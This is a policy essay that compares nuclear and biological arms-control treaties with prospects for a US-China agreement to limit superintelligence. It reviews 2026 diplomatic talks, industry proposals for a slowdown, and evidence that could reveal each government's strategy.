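Governments have had to decide several times whether to limit a weapon that threatened all of them. The treaties on nuclear and biological weapons are the nearest precedents for one on superintelligence, but the incentives were different. A nuclear bomb in storage poses little danger to its owner, whereas an AI that escaped control could kill the people who built it. A state that took this risk seriously would have less reason to cheat on an AI treaty than on a nuclear one. But it might also gain more by cheating, because a secret superintelligence might let it defeat its rivals, while a few secret bombs would not have let either superpower defeat the other.

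### The Baruch Plan

In mid-1946 the United States had about nine nuclear weapons and no other country had any. American officials knew the monopoly would end. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and the plants that made material for bombs. The committee thought inspectors alone could not reliably catch a government that diverted material from its own power stations. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June, added that no great power should be able to veto punishment of a country that broke the rules. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs last, once the controls were working.

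The plan depended mainly on the United States and the Soviet Union, which disagreed about who should make concessions first. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet Union proposed that all countries ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and discuss controls separately. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and stop its secret bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, but the Soviet Union never agreed to it, and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

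Two rational governments could have failed in the same way. Each proposal required one side to weaken itself and rely on the other's promise, which is Fearon's commitment problem. Inspectors in a country as closed as the Soviet Union would also have learned about much more than uranium. Stalin may also have preferred having a bomb to a world without any. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945. If he would have refused any plan, the two countries were in deadlock.

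American misjudgement and domestic politics made a deal even less likely. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, but it took four. A government that expects a long monopoly has little reason to improve its offer. In August 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, so Congress might well have refused to hand them to an international authority.

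### The test ban of 1963

By the mid-1950s the public could see the harm from nuclear testing. In 1954 fallout from an American test in the Pacific landed on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Researchers in St Louis later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the leaders of both superpowers.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests. Each side could detect the other's explosions in the air or under water from outside its territory, but a small underground test was hard to tell from an earthquake, so the Americans asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. Nikita Khrushchev, who suspected that inspectors would spy, offered no more than three. He believed that American negotiators had already told his officials that about three would be enough, and he felt cheated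 when President Kennedy wanted more. Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept so few.

In a speech in June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He gave up little, because the country had just finished a long series of tests, but Khrushchev welcomed the promise and Soviet newspapers printed the speech. In July, negotiators in Moscow left underground tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty and finished it in less than two weeks. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

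None of the three has tested in the atmosphere since. France and China refused to sign, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Their tests added fallout but did not destroy the treaty's value, whereas one country outside a ban on superintelligence might destroy the value of that ban.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty did much more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race. The United States carried out most of its thousand or so nuclear tests underground after signing it. Like the countries that gave up CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, the nuclear powers had a reasonable substitute for what they gave up. States might find a ban on superintelligence similarly easy to accept if specialised AI could provide most of the benefits they wanted, but not if they wanted superintelligence for military dominance.

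### Keeping the bomb from other countries

Kennedy also warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union largely wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 together, although they were backing opposite sides in Vietnam. Each feared that more countries, including some of its own allies, would get nuclear weapons. The treaty required both to negotiate in good faith about disarmament, but not to give up any weapons.

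Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than Kennedy feared. Almost every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including South Africa, which dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, is the only country to have left and built a bomb.

Inspectors at first visited only the sites that governments declared, so Iraq, a member, could hide a weapons programme from them until it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Many countries have since accepted wider inspections. An AI treaty that monitored only registered data centres would have the same weakness as the early inspections.

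Scher and colleagues propose a treaty in which the two leaders, the United States and China, would first have to restrain themselves and then bring in everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good precedent for the second stage but a poor one for the first.

### Counting missiles

By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Both could also see that if one built missile defences, the other would build more missiles to get through them. In 1972 they limited missile defences to two sites each and froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Each would use its own satellites to check that the other was complying, and both agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites.

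Each side could use satellites to count the other's silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. The freeze did not cover warheads, and both sides fitted more to each missile, so their arsenals kept growing. A limit on AI chips could similarly lead developers to get more out of each chip, which is one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research too.

Satellites did reveal one clear violation. In 1983 American analysts spotted a huge radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the breach until 1989 and then agreed to dismantle the station. The United States could tolerate six years of argument because one radar did not decide the arms race. Members of a treaty on superintelligence might have to settle such a dispute in weeks.

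President Carter signed a second missile agreement with the Soviet Union in 1979 but asked the Senate to delay considering it after the Soviets invaded Afghanistan. Both countries mostly kept to its limits anyway until 1986, when President Reagan said the United States would no longer do so. Treaties signed in 1987 and 1991 required deep cuts and allowed each country to carry out inspections on the other's territory. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 weapons in 1986 to about 12,000, although the end of the Cold War would probably have brought large cuts without any treaty.

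The last agreement in this series, New START, took effect in 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each to inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because of American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. The US State Department later judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024. Both sides roughly kept to the limits without inspections, which suggests that neither saw much to gain from a few more warheads.

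New START expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Donald Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep respecting its central limits while they worked out a new agreement. The association campaigns for disarmament and regards the refusal as a wasted opportunity. But a government that expected to have to deter China as well as Russia might reasonably have wanted the freedom to deploy more warheads.

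According to *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026), Trump had promised to "just do a better agreement", this time including China. China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025 and the United States about 3,700, not counting those awaiting dismantlement. Equal limits would therefore either require the United States to destroy most of its arsenal or allow China to expand its own sixfold. Trump has said that when he asks China to stop building weapons, China asks him to cut 2,000 American ones. The two countries would face a similar dispute over AI chips, where the United States is also ahead.

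Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps towards limits. They also repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as Reagan and Gorbachev first said in 1985. The five main nuclear powers had said the same in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

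Governments have readily let other disputes end talks about a danger that both sides said they shared. China and the United States held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue them because it objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan. The United States broke off similar talks with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### A ban without inspectors

In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and that a country with nuclear weapons did not need them. They also did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap means of mass killing. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and stockpiling these weapons, took effect in 1975 with the Soviet Union as one of its sponsors. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the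 UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme just as it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, many of them for Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had breached the convention.

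Cheating made some sense for a government that expected to get away with it and thought the weapons might be useful in a war. But the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear warheads, and a smallpox epidemic could have spread back to its own people. Part of the explanation is that many of the programme's scientists thought the United States was cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he believed this until he toured American sites in 1991 and found no such programme. Another part is that the military and leading biologists gained money and influence from the work, which the biologists had lobbied for.

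This case is the most worrying precedent for a treaty on superintelligence. A government signed a ban, then broke it for more than a decade by making smallpox that could have killed its own citizens. Its officials presumably thought they could control the smallpox, and a government that secretly built superintelligence could think the same about its AI.

Countries later tried to add inspections to the convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would be unlikely to catch a cheat but might expose secrets about its biological defences and its drug companies. In Coe and Vaynman's model, states do not reach a deal under those conditions, and countries have not agreed on inspections since.

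### How much does rational bargaining explain?

These governments mostly kept limits that their rivals could check from a distance. They failed to agree when checking would have exposed too much, and the Soviet Union broke a ban that nobody could check. Theories of rational bargaining predict this pattern, and wiser leaders would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan.

The United States and the Soviet Union came closer to agreeing on a full test ban in 1963. They were only four inspections a year apart, and clearer communication between their negotiators might have narrowed the gap, though they had also not settled what inspectors could do. Domestic politics mattered more in 1979, and again in 1999, when the US Senate rejected a later treaty banning all nuclear tests. The Soviet germ weapons programme is the hardest case to explain by rational calculation alone, because it rested partly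 on a false belief about the United States and served the interests of the institutes that carried it out.

These cases are more useful for showing what made an agreement easier or harder than for estimating the odds of an AI treaty. Arguably, three of the five efforts worked: the Partial Test Ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the missile treaties. Even if the five were a random sample of independent cases, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The sample is not random, because the cases are famous and deals that no government ever proposed are missing. The cases are also not independent, because the same two superpowers dominated all of them and each treaty made the next one easier to negotiate.

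### What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI?

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration set no limits. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva the following May to discuss AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the dialogue mainly as a way to steady relations with the United States, while the Americans wanted to discuss specific security risks.

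Talks resumed in September 2026 under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They were the first official talks devoted to AI since Trump's return to office, according to Chen (2026), *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. China's commerce ministry confirmed that they were part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Xi then visited Washington, and both governments announced an agreement. The White House said the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", and would create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about systems that far exceed human abilities.

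*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are almost identical. China's State Council described a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The American text promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese text promised it "in November 2026".

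Neither passage mentions a limit on AI development, an inspection or a penalty. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

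### Did the November exchange take place?

Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not defined them (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report).

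The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions. Neither this account nor the Reuters report describes a separate session in which officials compared testing methods, so it is unclear whether officials held the exchange due in November or the leaders' conversation replaced it.

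Even if both governments keep the promise Bessent described, it will do little to prevent a loss of control. The rule would apply to armed forces deciding whether to attack, but the AI most likely to escape control might be a research system inside a company. Each government would also find it hard to check that an officer on the other side had made a decision instead of approving whatever the AI recommended.

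Meanwhile, the two countries kept competing. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to strain relations. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

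### What do the two governments say they want?

Trump's statements about AI changed during the autumn, but less than it may seem. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 24 September, before his talks with Xi in Washington, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

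He had become more willing to admit that AI carries risks, but he still rejected anything that might cause the United States to lose its lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, took a similar position after the September agreement, welcoming dialogue but writing that it must not "drift toward global governance". Stan reports that the United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

China's leaders have talked more about control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for AI to remain under human control, and he repeated the phrase in Washington and Shenzhen. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House on the same day that Trump claimed China wanted to leave AI as it was. But Xinhua's report on Shenzhen includes no offer from Xi to limit the training of AI models or to admit inspectors. The Chinese government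 is also pushing companies to adopt AI across the economy and to make their own advanced chips.

A state that leads in AI has reason to play down its fear, and a state that is behind has reason to exaggerate the danger. Trump's "hoax" remark and Xi's remark about "human control" are therefore weaker evidence of what they believe than if neither had anything to gain.

### Proposals to slow down

The most detailed American proposals for a slowdown have come from outside the government. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and in November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law for the leading AI companies. The law would include the power to block risky training and the wait of 60 to 90 days. It would also require companies to assess the risks of their models, have outsiders test them and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. Amodei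 opposes a general pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported his September call, but that did not commit them to every part of the later plan.

The wait is meant for the step that many people fear most, in which AI systems speed up the design of their successors. Because the law would apply to all the leading American companies, none would fall behind another by waiting. It would not bind Chinese companies, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest of these could catch up with a paused United States in about six months. Two waits of 60 to 90 days would take four to six months. American companies would still make some progress during a wait, so they would lose less time than that, but a few waits could use up much of their lead. Congress would accept the plan more readily if China adopted a similar rule and each country could check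 that the other was following it.

The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had asked for work on the tools this would require. The Plan A scenario and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues go much further than Amodei, because both include international limits on development. Neither government has adopted any of these proposals.

### How could one tell the explanations apart?

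As of early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. This could be because they are in a stag hunt without enough trust, because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, or because at least one government believes the danger is too small to justify even a mutual pause. Talks without limits seem about equally likely under all three explanations, so they should barely change anyone's view of which is right.

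Better evidence would come from situations in which the three kinds of state would act differently:

| Situation | State in a stag hunt | State in a prisoner's dilemma | State that prefers a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rival visibly stops first | Stops too | Keeps going, unless it fears retaliation | Keeps going |
| Its rival offers an equal pause with fast, reliable inspections and penalties | Signs | Signs | Refuses |
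| It could break a pause in secret | Keeps the pause | Breaks it | Breaks it |

None of these situations has arisen with AI. The last would be the hardest to observe because outsiders might learn of the cheating only from a defector years later, as they did with the Soviet germ programme. A refusal would not be conclusive either. A president might reject a good treaty because the Senate would never pass it, or because he thought the inspections would expose too much.

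The American restrictions on chips are weak evidence of how dangerous the government thinks AI is, because it would want to slow China down whether it meant to race or wanted a pause but distrusted China. Its opposition to "robust regulation" at home is stronger evidence. A government that feared losing control of AI could require its own companies to take precautions that barely slowed them, whatever China did. An administration that resists even these probably thinks the danger is small, although lobbying by AI companies could produce the same policy. The evidence about China is harder to interpret, because its leaders give up nothing by calling for human control.

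Spending on verification would be a more useful sign. A government that does not want a treaty has little use for inspection technology, and developing it does not slow the race. A large joint programme to test monitoring hardware would therefore be evidence against deadlock. It would not show whether states are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, since they would want inspections in either. The choice of officials matters too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that support from the two leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up.

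The incident channel could also test whether the two governments are acting in good faith. A government that reported a serious failure in one of its own laboratories would be admitting a weakness to its rival, and one that only wanted to look cooperative would prefer to keep quiet. Reporting an incident that the rival could not have discovered for itself would therefore be better evidence of good faith than another joint statement.
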